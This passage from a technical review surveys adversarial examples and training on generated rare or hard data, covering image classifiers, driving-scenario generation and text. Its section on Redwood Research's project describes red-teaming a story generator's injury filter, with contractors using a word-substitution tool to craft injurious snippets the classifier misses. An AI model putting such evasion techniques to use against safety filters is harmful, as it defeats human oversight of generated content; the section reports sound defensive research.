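Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on pictures whose manifold they knew exactly. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. They let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The realistic picture of the same letter and typeface closest to the altered one was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the picture in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

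Some of this follows from geometry alone. A FONTS picture has 784 pixel values, but for a given letter and typeface, only six numbers determine them all. Almost any change to the pixels leaves the manifold unless it is chosen to match a change in those six numbers, so the result doesn't prove that classifiers are especially weak off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues also found their classifiers much harder to fool when the altered picture had to stay on the manifold, which is better evidence.

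In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive generator, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Under this model, adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 8 intensity steps typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of ordinary photographs, although people could barely see the changes. The team concluded that such examples fool classifiers mainly because the training data contain almost nothing like them. These examples lie off the data manifold rather than in a sparse part of it, so they are not rare in the sense used so far.

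But random noise of the same size as a gradient attack also lowered the likelihood, and it reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the attack reduced it to 0%. A low likelihood is therefore not enough to make a classifier fail. The noise may have lowered the likelihood by adding fine detail, since Karczewski and colleagues' blurred faces suggest that likelihood largely reflects how much detail a picture contains.

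*PixelDefend* also uses the generator as a defence. Before classifying a picture, it slightly changes the pixel values to make the picture more likely under the generator, which should undo the attacker's changes. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% under the strongest attack tried at 8 steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced this to 9% with a better attack. Adding the defence to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

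### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can also fail on realistic pictures close to a known one, such as a handwritten 8 that has lost its tail. Stutz and colleagues call these on-manifold adversarial examples if the true class hasn't changed. They found them by searching the inputs of a generative model instead of pixel values. They used a separate model for each class, which helps keep the labels right.

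They argue that these are ordinary generalisation errors, like those any classifier makes on new data. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, except against classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. So more realistic data improved accuracy without making the classifier more robust to small perturbations. However, the networks were small, and most of the images were simple and greyscale.

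Stutz and colleagues then trained on the on-manifold examples. If $G$ is the generator and $z_i$ the input from which it reproduces training picture $i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\zeta)),\,y_i\big).$$

This is adversarial training with the attacker confined to pictures the generator can produce. The limit $\eta$ applies to each entry of the generator's input. Clean accuracy rose clearly on FONTS, especially with few training pictures, and somewhat less on EMNIST. The benefit largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because the generator imitated those pictures less well. Training on the most damaging shifts and rotations, which need no generator, restored the benefit and worked better than training on random ones.

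On FONTS, ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same clean accuracy, presumably because the classifier has to learn about noise patterns as well as letters.

### Two spheres

Not everyone accepts that adversarial examples work because they leave the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem in which they could look for errors on the manifold itself. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3.

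A network trained on 50 million points classified all 20 million test points correctly. Yet a search confined to the spheres found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this closeness follows from the error rate. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

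$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ above it. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

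The errors on the spheres are hard examples but not rare ones. The data are equally dense everywhere on each sphere, so density can't guide a sampler toward the errors. A sampler that used the classifier's loss could find them.

For photographs, the limit explains much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. These errors were much closer than the error rate required, so adversarial training could still push them farther away.

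The vulnerability isn't inevitable on the spheres either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier there from a modest amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simple network suited to the problem learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points, though not from one million, so additional realistic data removed the adversarial examples in that case. But each sphere extends in 499 of the 500 directions around any of its points, so realistic data cover almost every direction an attacker could use. The manifold of photographs extends in a much smaller share of directions, so realistic photographs leave most directions uncovered.

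### A worked example

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers $(x_1,x_2)$, and every realistic input has the form $(x_1,0)$. The label $y$ is the sign of $x_1$. A classifier computes the score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of $s$. Its weights $(w_1,w_2)$ are $(1,10)$, where the 10 could be left over from random initialization.

This classifier gets every realistic input right, however rare, because $x_2$ is always 0. With the usual loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, the gradient on the second weight is

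$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2}=-\,y\,\sigma(-ys)\,x_2,\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

which is 0 at every realistic input. A generator could add a billion of them and the second weight would still be 10.

If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.2, the worst shift moves $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,-0.2)$. The score drops from 1 to $0.8-2=-1.2$, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. In general, the attack lowers $ys$ by $0.2\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. The adversarial training loss therefore has a gradient of 0.15 with respect to the second weight at this point, and training shrinks that weight towards 0. With weights $(1,0)$, the score under attack is 0.8 and the classifier gives the right answer.

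The example slightly overstates the case against generated data. Realistic inputs close to the boundary, such as $(0.1,0)$, get low scores, so training on them raises the first weight, $w_1$. Once $w_1$ exceeds 2.5, the classifier classifies $(1,0)$ correctly under attack, even though the second weight is still 10. To do the same at $(0.3,0)$, it would need $w_1$ above 20. Hard examples could help indirectly, but they don't remove the weakness.

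Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would also remove the second weight, because nothing in the data keeps it large. But real networks trained with weight decay remain vulnerable, presumably because their vulnerable weights, unlike the one in the example, help classify ordinary pictures.

### When generated examples are slightly off the manifold

Real generators make small errors, so the images they produce don't lie exactly on the manifold. In the example, suppose $x_2$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05 in generated inputs, whatever their label. At $x_1=1$ the scores are then 1.5 and 0.5. The input with the lower score has the larger effect on the weights, so on average training now shrinks the second weight. But the average gradient is about 0.005, roughly a thirtieth of that in adversarial training. When the weight has fallen to 1, the gradient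 is only 0.0005, compared with 0.07 in adversarial training.

The generator's errors could also depend on the label. If it gives positive examples an $x_2$ of 0.05 and negative ones −0.05, $x_2$ predicts the class, and training increases the weight on it. The classifier then relies on a flaw in the generator and becomes easier to attack. This would not show up in its accuracy on real inputs, where $x_2$ is always 0.

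A photograph can be changed in thousands of directions that lead off the data manifold, and an attacker picks the worst combination of them. A generator's errors are random, so training on them is a poor substitute for training on attacks.

### Attacks on and off the manifold together

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues tested the same idea with real networks. They replaced 69,480 ImageNet training photographs from ten broad classes with the closest pictures that StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, could produce, so all the training pictures lay exactly on a known manifold. They converted 7,200 test photographs in the same way.

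They trained the same network normally, with ordinary adversarial training, with on-manifold adversarial training, and with both kinds of attack together. The small perturbations were limited to 4 steps. In the fog test, an attacker chooses the most damaging artificial fog. None of the classifiers was trained on artificial fog. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | Small perturbations | On-manifold attack | Fog |
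|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Small perturbations | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 |
| On-manifold attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 |

On-manifold training raised clean accuracy by more than 3 points but left the classifier with almost no robustness to small perturbations, much as we would expect from the worked example. This is the closest available evidence on how hard generated pictures would affect that kind of robustness. It is indirect because the search stayed near each training picture, which a guided sampler doesn't have to do.

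Ordinary adversarial training reached only 7.23% accuracy under the on-manifold attack. Training on both kinds of attack kept nearly all of its robustness to small perturbations and had higher clean accuracy than either normal or ordinary adversarial training. When Lin and colleagues counted a picture as correct only if several small-perturbation attacks all failed on it, combined training fell slightly further behind ordinary adversarial training, with 36.66% accuracy compared with 38.80%. They didn't use AutoAttack, so all these figures may be a little too high.

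The combination also did better than ordinary adversarial training on all seven kinds of attack not used in training. For example, accuracy rose from 46.39% to 51.19% under artificial snow and from 50.32% to 56.09% under elastic distortions. This gain is important because *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes poor performance on unseen attacks as a weakness of adversarial training. One alternative is to train on every type of perturbation, or on the worst type for each picture, but this requires listing the types in advance.

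Lin and colleagues also tested the same classifiers on the original photographs, which StyleGAN can't reproduce exactly. The combination again had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (74.72% against 71.08%) and did much better under fog (36.25% against 23.28%). But it lost 2.7 points under small perturbations, and it no longer had an advantage on every unseen attack. For one attack, four of the five classifiers have identical scores on the photographs and the StyleGAN versions, which looks like a copying error, so that comparison is best ignored.

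The results were less favourable when they started from TRADES. Adding on-manifold attacks raised clean accuracy from 69.88% to 73.17% but lowered accuracy under small perturbations from 46.06% to 42.57%. Stutz and colleagues had also found that mixing the two kinds of training improves accuracy but somewhat reduces robustness.

Each training step needs two five-step searches instead of one, and the on-manifold search computes gradients through the generator as well as the classifier. Training therefore takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training with the same number of training steps. The method also requires training the generator and finding the generator input that reproduces each training image.

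### Adversarial examples without a distance limit

On-manifold attacks still start from a known picture. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) drops that requirement. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any picture that the classifier labels differently than people do, however far it lies from known pictures. For example, a picture of an overturned school bus counts if the classifier labels it as something else.

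One study used a generative adversarial network to make pictures meant to fool a classifier. It counted a picture as a success only if it fooled the classifier and most of five people still saw the intended class. Against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, 85.2% of the generated pictures succeeded, while the best published small-perturbation attack succeeded on 10.4%. For a classifier that sorted faces by gender, the figures were 91.1% and 20.5%. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two attacks had different goals, but adversarial training clearly gave little protection against the generated pictures.

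A mathematical guarantee didn't help either. One digit classifier came with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of pictures, yet 88.8% of the pictures generated to fool it did so. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing pictures.

Most of these pictures relied on mistakes specific to one classifier. Five other classifiers correctly labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained one. A fixed set of such pictures would therefore soon stop being useful as training data, because the classifier changes as it learns.

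*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found something similar. Training on the generated pictures quickly protected a classifier against a fixed generator, but not against one that kept adapting to the classifier. Training on small perturbations can give equally specific protection. In *PixelDefend*, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a one-step attack had 91% accuracy under that attack when each pixel value could change by up to 8 intensity levels, but 7% under an attack that took several steps.

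### Training on adversarial pictures from a diffusion model

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to make unrestricted adversarial examples and trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on them. One classifier was trained on altered versions of real pictures, and another on pictures the model generated from scratch. The table compares their accuracies, in percent, with those of a classifier from ordinary adversarial training that limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value.

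| Test | Altered real pictures | Pictures from scratch | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 81.8 | 61.2 | 90.2 |
| Up to 8 steps per value | 8.0 | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| Limited total change | 7.8 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| JPEG corruption | 3.0 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Recolouring | 39.0 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Perceptual attack | 35.6 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Spatial warping | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The generated pictures helped most against the perceptual attack, which limits how much a picture changes as measured by a neural network, instead of how much its pixel values change. Ordinary adversarial training gave no protection against this attack. Adversarial training did better on small perturbations, and the comparison understates its advantage because the classifier in the last column was not trained for a limit of 8 steps per value. Classifiers trained for that limit usually exceed 50% accuracy.

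Chen and colleagues say that all their classifiers gained some robustness against every attack, but 1.5% under spatial warping barely counts as robustness. Clean accuracy also fell well below the 94.7% that the same network reached with normal training, by 13 points with altered pictures and by more than 33 with pictures made from scratch. Wrong labels may account for some of the larger drop.

Training on the pictures made from scratch gave 22.8% robust accuracy, while Lin and colleagues' on-manifold training gave almost none, probably because the pictures made from scratch aren't quite on the manifold. The method adds small changes aimed at the classifier while each picture forms, and the diffusion model may not remove all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that such images tend to drift off the manifold as errors build up during denoising.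 Any aimed changes that remain point in directions that hurt the classifier, unlike the random errors in the worked example, so training on them should improve robustness more.

Adversarially trained classifiers also remain vulnerable to newer attacks of this kind, according to the same 2026 paper. This is little evidence of how training on the images these attacks produce would affect a classifier.

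Speed is another obstacle. In a test on faces, AdvDiffuser took 12.8 seconds per picture, about half as long as the earlier generative adversarial network. At that speed, making one adversarial version of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take more than seven days on a single processor. CIFAR-10's pictures are smaller and should take less time, but adversarial training normally makes new examples in every epoch, often for hundreds of epochs.

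### The methods side by side

The next table compares these methods with those from earlier sections. The results come from different datasets and networks, so only the direction and rough size of each effect are comparable. Gains are relative to normal training unless otherwise noted. A dash means that no experiment described so far provides a figure.

| Training method | Small perturbations | Rare examples | Shifts and other attacks | Clean accuracy | Computing cost |
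|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large gain | – | Gain on some attacks, little against on-manifold ones | Usually falls | About 9 times as much per step, with a ten-step attack |
| Adversarial training with ordinary generated pictures | Larger gain | – | – | Higher than without them | The same per step, plus making the pictures once |
| Rare or hard generated pictures, no attacks | – | Gain | Gain on some shifts | Mostly the same or higher | About 2 to 7 times as long per picture as unguided generation |
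| On-manifold attacks only | Almost no gain | – | Gain on some attacks | Rises | A search through the generator at every step |
| On-manifold attacks and small perturbations | Slightly less than adversarial training | – | More than adversarial training on most attacks | Higher than adversarial training | At least twice adversarial training |
| Adversarial pictures from a diffusion model | Small gain | – | Gain on some attacks | Falls by 13 to 34 points | Seconds per picture, repeated as the classifier changes |

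Only one method in the table has a result for rare examples, and that method has no result for small perturbations. So no experiment in the table compares adversarial training with generated rare pictures on both.

Researchers have already trained classifiers on rare or hard generated pictures, so they would only need to run AutoAttack on these classifiers to get the missing figure for small perturbations. I would be surprised if it were far above 0%.

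 The missing figures for rare examples would take slightly more work, since somebody would first have to rank the test pictures by rarity.

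## Does the approach work for driving and for text?

Drivers nearly always avoid dangerous situations, so recorded driving contains very few of them. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* that these situations become even rarer as a self-driving system improves. A good system's own records therefore contain little data for learning about accidents.

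The STRIVE method alters recorded traffic until a car collides while under the control of its planner, the part that decides where to drive. Each scenario consists of every vehicle's position, heading and speed at half-second intervals. It needs no pictures because the method assumes that the car already has the other vehicles' locations.

### Searching for a plausible collision

STRIVE searches the inputs of a generative model of traffic, much as Stutz and colleagues searched the inputs of a generator of letters. A search that could move the other cars freely would soon make one jump sideways into the planner's path. The model is a variational autoencoder trained on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Given a map and the last two seconds of traffic, it draws a list of numbers $z_i$ from a Gaussian for each vehicle $i$ and turns these lists into the next six seconds of motion. It outputs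 accelerations, which a simple formula for how cars steer converts into positions, so no car can slide sideways.

The search starts from a real scene and repeats four steps:

1. The traffic model turns the current lists into trajectories for the other vehicles.
2. The planner drives through this traffic and reacts to it.
3. The search adjusts one more list, $z_{\text{plan}}$, until the traffic model's prediction for the planner's car matches what the planner did. The prediction can then stand in for the planner, which may not allow anyone to compute gradients through it.
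4. The search changes the other vehicles' lists to bring them closer to the predicted trajectory.

Let $d_{it}$ be the distance between vehicle $i$ and the planner's predicted position at time $t$. The last step lowers

$$\sum_{i,t}\delta_{it}\,d_{it}^2,\qquad \delta_{it}=\frac{e^{-d_{it}}}{\sum_{j,s}e^{-d_{js}}} .$$

The weights $\delta_{it}$ are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. If three vehicles are at distances of 2, 5 and 5 at a single moment, the nearest gets a weight of 0.91 and the others about 0.05 each. The search therefore concentrates on one vehicle without anyone having to choose it in advance.

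Other terms penalise unlikely lists $z_i$, large departures from the recorded scene, driving off the road and collisions among the other vehicles. However, STRIVE multiplies the penalty for an unlikely $z_i$ by $1-\sum_t\delta_{it}$, so the penalty almost vanishes for the vehicle about to hit the planner. Rempe and colleagues made this exception because the traffic model's training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. The traffic model therefore keeps the surrounding traffic realistic but constrains the most important vehicle least. Lee and Choi's projection would probably make collisions hard to produce for the same reason.

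Some of the resulting collisions are unavoidable, for instance when several cars close in on the planner's car at once. A second search keeps the other vehicles' trajectories fixed and looks for a safe one for the planner's car. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario. For the planner described below, 86.8% of the collisions passed this check. But the search uses the other vehicles' full trajectories, including what happens later, so the safe trajectory may swerve before the other driver has done anything unusual. A scenario can therefore pass even if no planner could have reacted in time.

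Rempe and colleagues tested what the traffic model contributed by comparing STRIVE with a search that directly controls the acceleration and steering of one chosen vehicle. This vehicle left the drivable area in 16.5% of scenarios, compared with 10.8% for STRIVE, and its average acceleration was twice as high. Its motion was also much less likely under the traffic model, but that comparison favours STRIVE because STRIVE uses the same model in its search.

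### What the scenarios did for the planner

The planner to be improved follows fixed rules. It assumes that other cars stay in their lanes, and it picks the trajectory that covers the most distance with a low estimated chance of collision. It collided in 1.2% of the scenes before STRIVE altered them and in 27.4% afterward.

Rempe and colleagues then searched for better values of the planner's settings, such as the maximum speed. They did not train a neural planner on the scenarios. The table shows how often the planner collided in held-out regular and generated scenes, and the average impact speed in the generated ones.

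| Scenes used for tuning | Collisions, regular (%) | Collisions, generated (%) | Impact speed, generated (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular only | 4.6 | 68.6 | 10.48 |
| Regular and generated | 6.0 | 51.4 | 13.88 |
| Separate settings for dangerous moments | 4.6 | 54.3 | 10.86 |

Tuning on both generated and regular scenes lowered the collision rate by 17.2 percentage points in generated scenes but raised it by 1.4 points in regular ones. By the same calculation as for rare pictures, the average collision rate falls only if more than about 7.5% of all scenes are dangerous, and the share on real roads is far lower.

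The remaining collisions also happened at higher speeds. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a rough calculation from these averages gives about 30% more total impact energy in the generated scenes after this tuning, despite fewer collisions.

Giving the planner a second group of settings for dangerous moments avoided most of the problem. A small learned component selects the group based on the last two seconds of traffic. Collisions in regular scenes returned to 4.6%, and most of the improvement in generated scenes remained. But all the dangerous scenes in this test came from STRIVE, so we don't know whether the component would detect a real near-collision. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 35 generated scenes, which would mean the planner's collisions fell from 24 to 19.

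The scenarios were more clearly useful as a test. Rempe and colleagues grouped the collisions by the direction of the other car and found that most of the head-on and rear-end ones happened with every setting they tried. The planner couldn't avoid these collisions because it couldn't change lanes. Tuning wouldn't have fixed this, but a developer who saw the pattern would know to add lane changing.

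### From trajectories to video

Many newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning one neural network turns camera images directly into driving decisions. Such a network can't use a scenario stored as a list of positions until it is rendered as video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this for scenarios aimed at one particular planner. It trains a simpler network to imitate the planner, uses gradients through the imitation to find dangerous scenes, filters them, renders the remaining scenes as video and retrains only the part of the planner that chooses the trajectory. The imitation serves the same purpose as STRIVE's predicted trajectory, but it copies the actual planner more closely. Attacks found on one network only partly carry over to another, so a poor imitation would yield scenes that the real planner handles easily.

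Other groups use world models, generative models that produce what a car's sensors would record over the course of a scene. Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the weather, place other vehicles or describe a scene in words, and the model generates camera images and laser scans. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

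Waymo says most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, whereas Genie 3 also learned from a huge collection of other videos. That matters because, with image classifiers, most of the gain on rare classes came from what the generator had learned elsewhere. The laser scans are harder to trust because Waymo taught the model to produce them after it had learned from ordinary video, and Waymo presumably has few real scans of elephants to compare with the generated ones.

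Waymo presents the model as a simulator and a stricter safety test. The announcement doesn't report that the cars drive better after training in it. Using generated scenes for testing is less risky than using them for training, which changes how the car drives. In a test, an engineer can watch a failure and dismiss it if the scene is unrealistic, for example if an elephant floats above the road. The test can still make the car look safer than it is if generated hazards are easier to notice than real ones.

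Nvidia makes synthetic data for both purposes. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) produces variations of recorded or hand-written driving scenes by changing their text descriptions. It reports that training on these variations improved both perception and driving decisions, especially in difficult scenarios. Its claim is stronger than Waymo's, but it comes from the company that built the system.

A year later, *Cosmos 3* (2026) described a dataset made with Nvidia's conventional simulator, Omniverse, instead of a learned video generator. A language model turns a written request into a simulated scene, which the simulator renders in many variations. The dataset covers emergency vehicles, cars cutting in, bad weather and pedestrians who take unusual paths. It is meant partly to stress-test world models, because real driving video contains too few of these cases. A world model trained on that video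 may handle them badly too, which would make it unreliable for checking the rare scenes it generates.

Realistic video doesn't show that training on it improves driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated video of tigers and horses on the road and reports an FVD of 64.97 on nuScenes, better than the other models it lists. This score, the video counterpart of FID, compares generated clips with nuScenes recordings, so it doesn't measure whether the tigers look right or whether a car trained on them would brake for one.

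*M4World* (2026) comes closer to measuring a benefit. Its developers had a detector that performed poorly on trucks hauling trees, and they had only a few clips of such trucks. They adapted a world model to those clips, generated 500 synthetic ones and added them to 50,000 real driving clips. Trained on this mix, the detector found substantially more of these trucks, and its performance on regular scenes stayed about the same.

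This is a real gain from training, but only in detecting one type of object, not in driving around it. A useful comparison would be to train on the few original clips, repeated 500 times in total. If that worked as well, the generator would have contributed nothing.

The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) considers validity the main limitation of generated safety-critical scenes. A generator steered towards a measure of danger can produce scenes that are physically impossible or in which people behave absurdly, and doing better on such scenes may not make real driving safer. The survey also finds no standard way to measure how many rare situations a synthetic dataset covers, how plausible they are, or how training on them affects safety when the car's own actions change what happens next.

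### Why improbable text is often nonsense

Rare text seems easier to find than rare pictures. A language model generates text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the exact probability of the whole text under the model, so nobody has to estimate it from neighbours in a feature space.

Producing less probable text is also easy. Developers usually do it by raising the temperature $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

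$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change, and higher values make them more equal. Suppose there are three possible next words, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At $T=2$ these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. If the same choice comes up 50 times, the chance of never picking the rarest word falls from about 61% at $T=1$ to about 2% at $T=2$.

Choosing rare words more often is not a good way to produce rare events. A story about an elephant on a motorway needs one surprising choice, followed by ordinary sentences about what happens next. In the example, the chance that exactly one of 50 words is of the rarest kind falls from 31% at $T=1$ to 8.5% at $T=2$, where the average is nearly four. If each of these words fits its sentence poorly, the text has about four mistakes instead of one unusual event. Low probability is a poor guide to rare events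 here, much as low likelihood was for pictures, where it mostly picked out fine detail.

### Finding hard text by hand

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) avoided nonsense by having people write the examples. They wanted a story generator whose characters are never injured. A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and a classifier blocked any continuation that it labeled as injurious. The dangerous error was failing to block a continuation that contained an injury.

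The hard examples came from three rounds of collection. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted as safe. GPT-3, a larger language model, then paraphrased these. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the injury score most. People labelled every example, including the paraphrases. Each new classifier trained on the same total number of snippets, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples rather than their number.

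On ordinary snippets, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after this training. To reach such a low rate, the team had set it to block any snippet with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. People still rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones, since the generator could produce another snippet when one was blocked.

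Two failures in a test are too few to show whether the training helped. Injuries made up 2.4% of ordinary snippets, so finding 2,447 of them required labelling about 100,000 snippets. Even if the true failure rate had halved, a test ten times larger, with a million labels, would show roughly 20 failures before the training and 10 after, a difference barely large enough to notice.

The classifier became harder to attack. The average time to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. But Redwood Research, which ran the project, later called its first account too positive. The classifier still made blatant mistakes. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher found a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

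Redwood Research also reports that, at the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier labeled more than 99% of the contractors' held-out tool-made snippets harmless, although about two thirds of them described injuries. The main tests used a very low threshold, which had hidden how little the classifier had learned from these examples.

Part of the reason may be that the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. Redwood Research suspects that the classifier learned to recognise the style of these snippets and flag it more readily, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The same could happen with pictures if a generator leaves visible traces in its hard examples. More frequent retraining might have prevented the problem in Redwood's project, because the contractors would have had to find new kinds of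 failure. The classifiers were also small, so the project doesn't rule out the approach.

Before settling on people to write the hard examples, Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do it. They rewarded it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, which is the less serious error. The model also kept writing similar snippets. They had no automatic way to tell whether a snippet described an injury, so they couldn't reward the model specifically for injuries that a classifier missed.

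### Sparse regions of gradient space

Generated examples are easier to check in mathematics because two attempts at the same problem should give the same answer. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) used this check to generate a million reasoning problems from sparse regions of the data without needing human-written answers to them.

They measure sparseness by what a problem would teach. For each problem and its solution, they compute the gradient of a small language model's loss, which gives the direction in which training on that problem would move the model's weights. Write $g(z)$ for this gradient. Training on problem $z$ lowers the loss on another problem $z'$ by an amount roughly proportional to

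$$g(z)\cdot g(z') .$$

A problem about trains and one about apples may lie close together if both need the same trick, even though they share few words. A new problem in a sparse region trains the model on something that few existing problems cover.

The team scale all gradients to length 1 before comparing them. A problem that the small model gets badly wrong usually has a larger gradient, and the scaling removes that difference. The method therefore targets rare problems and doesn't directly favour hard ones.

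For text, the method repeatedly clusters the existing problems by their gradients and has a language model write new ones after seeing five examples. It keeps a new problem only if its cluster is among the smaller half by size. This is rejection sampling, which suits a language model because writing another problem takes little compute. To check a new problem, a second model solves it three times, and the method keeps the problem if at least two answers agree.

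To find out whether this kind of variety matters, Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on different subsets of generated data. Their measure of variety, G-Vendi, is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the gradients' spread that lies along direction $i$. It works as an effective number of directions. If the gradients spread equally over 100 directions, the score is 100. If there are two directions and one has 90% of the spread, the score is about 1.4.

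The table shows rank correlations between several measures and accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, for sets of equal size. Language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Measure of the training set | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

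Text has higher perplexity when it is less probable under a language model. Training text with higher perplexity was associated with lower accuracy in mathematics but higher accuracy in language inference, so perplexity alone doesn't reliably predict which text will help.

A smaller experiment compared the effects of varying the example problems and varying the personas (descriptions of a person that the prompt included). One set of problems came from many example problems but only 100 personas, and the other came from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training problems each, models scored 54.8 after training on the first set and 38.2 after training on the second, even though the second set was more varied as measured by embeddings. New personas change the topic and wording of a problem but not the reasoning, much as guidance can change the colours in a picture of a spaniel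 but leave the dog the same.

After training on the full million problems, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model averaged 72.8%, although its training solutions came from a generator about 20 times as large. The starting models and training data differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using sparse regions. Comparing the methods as the number of problems grows is more informative, because ordinary generation and generation with personas stopped improving the model somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, while selection from sparse clusters continued to help beyond that.

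### Possible, rare and hard

Generated scenes and texts need a validity check for the same reason as generated pictures, but an automatic check tends to discard the hardest examples along with the invalid ones. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, and its wrong answers never match. A filter that requires at least two of three answers to agree would then keep 97% of easy problems but only 22% of hard ones. It can't distinguish a problem with no solution from one that is too difficult for the model. STRIVE's check has a similar weakness, because a failed search for a safe trajectory doesn't prove that none exists. People could inspect a sample of the rejected examples to estimate how many were valid.

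In driving, too, rare examples are not always hard. An elephant on the road is extremely rare, but a car that brakes for any large obstacle may need no training on elephants. The tree-hauling truck was a better choice because the detector was already known to miss it and real clips of it were scarce.
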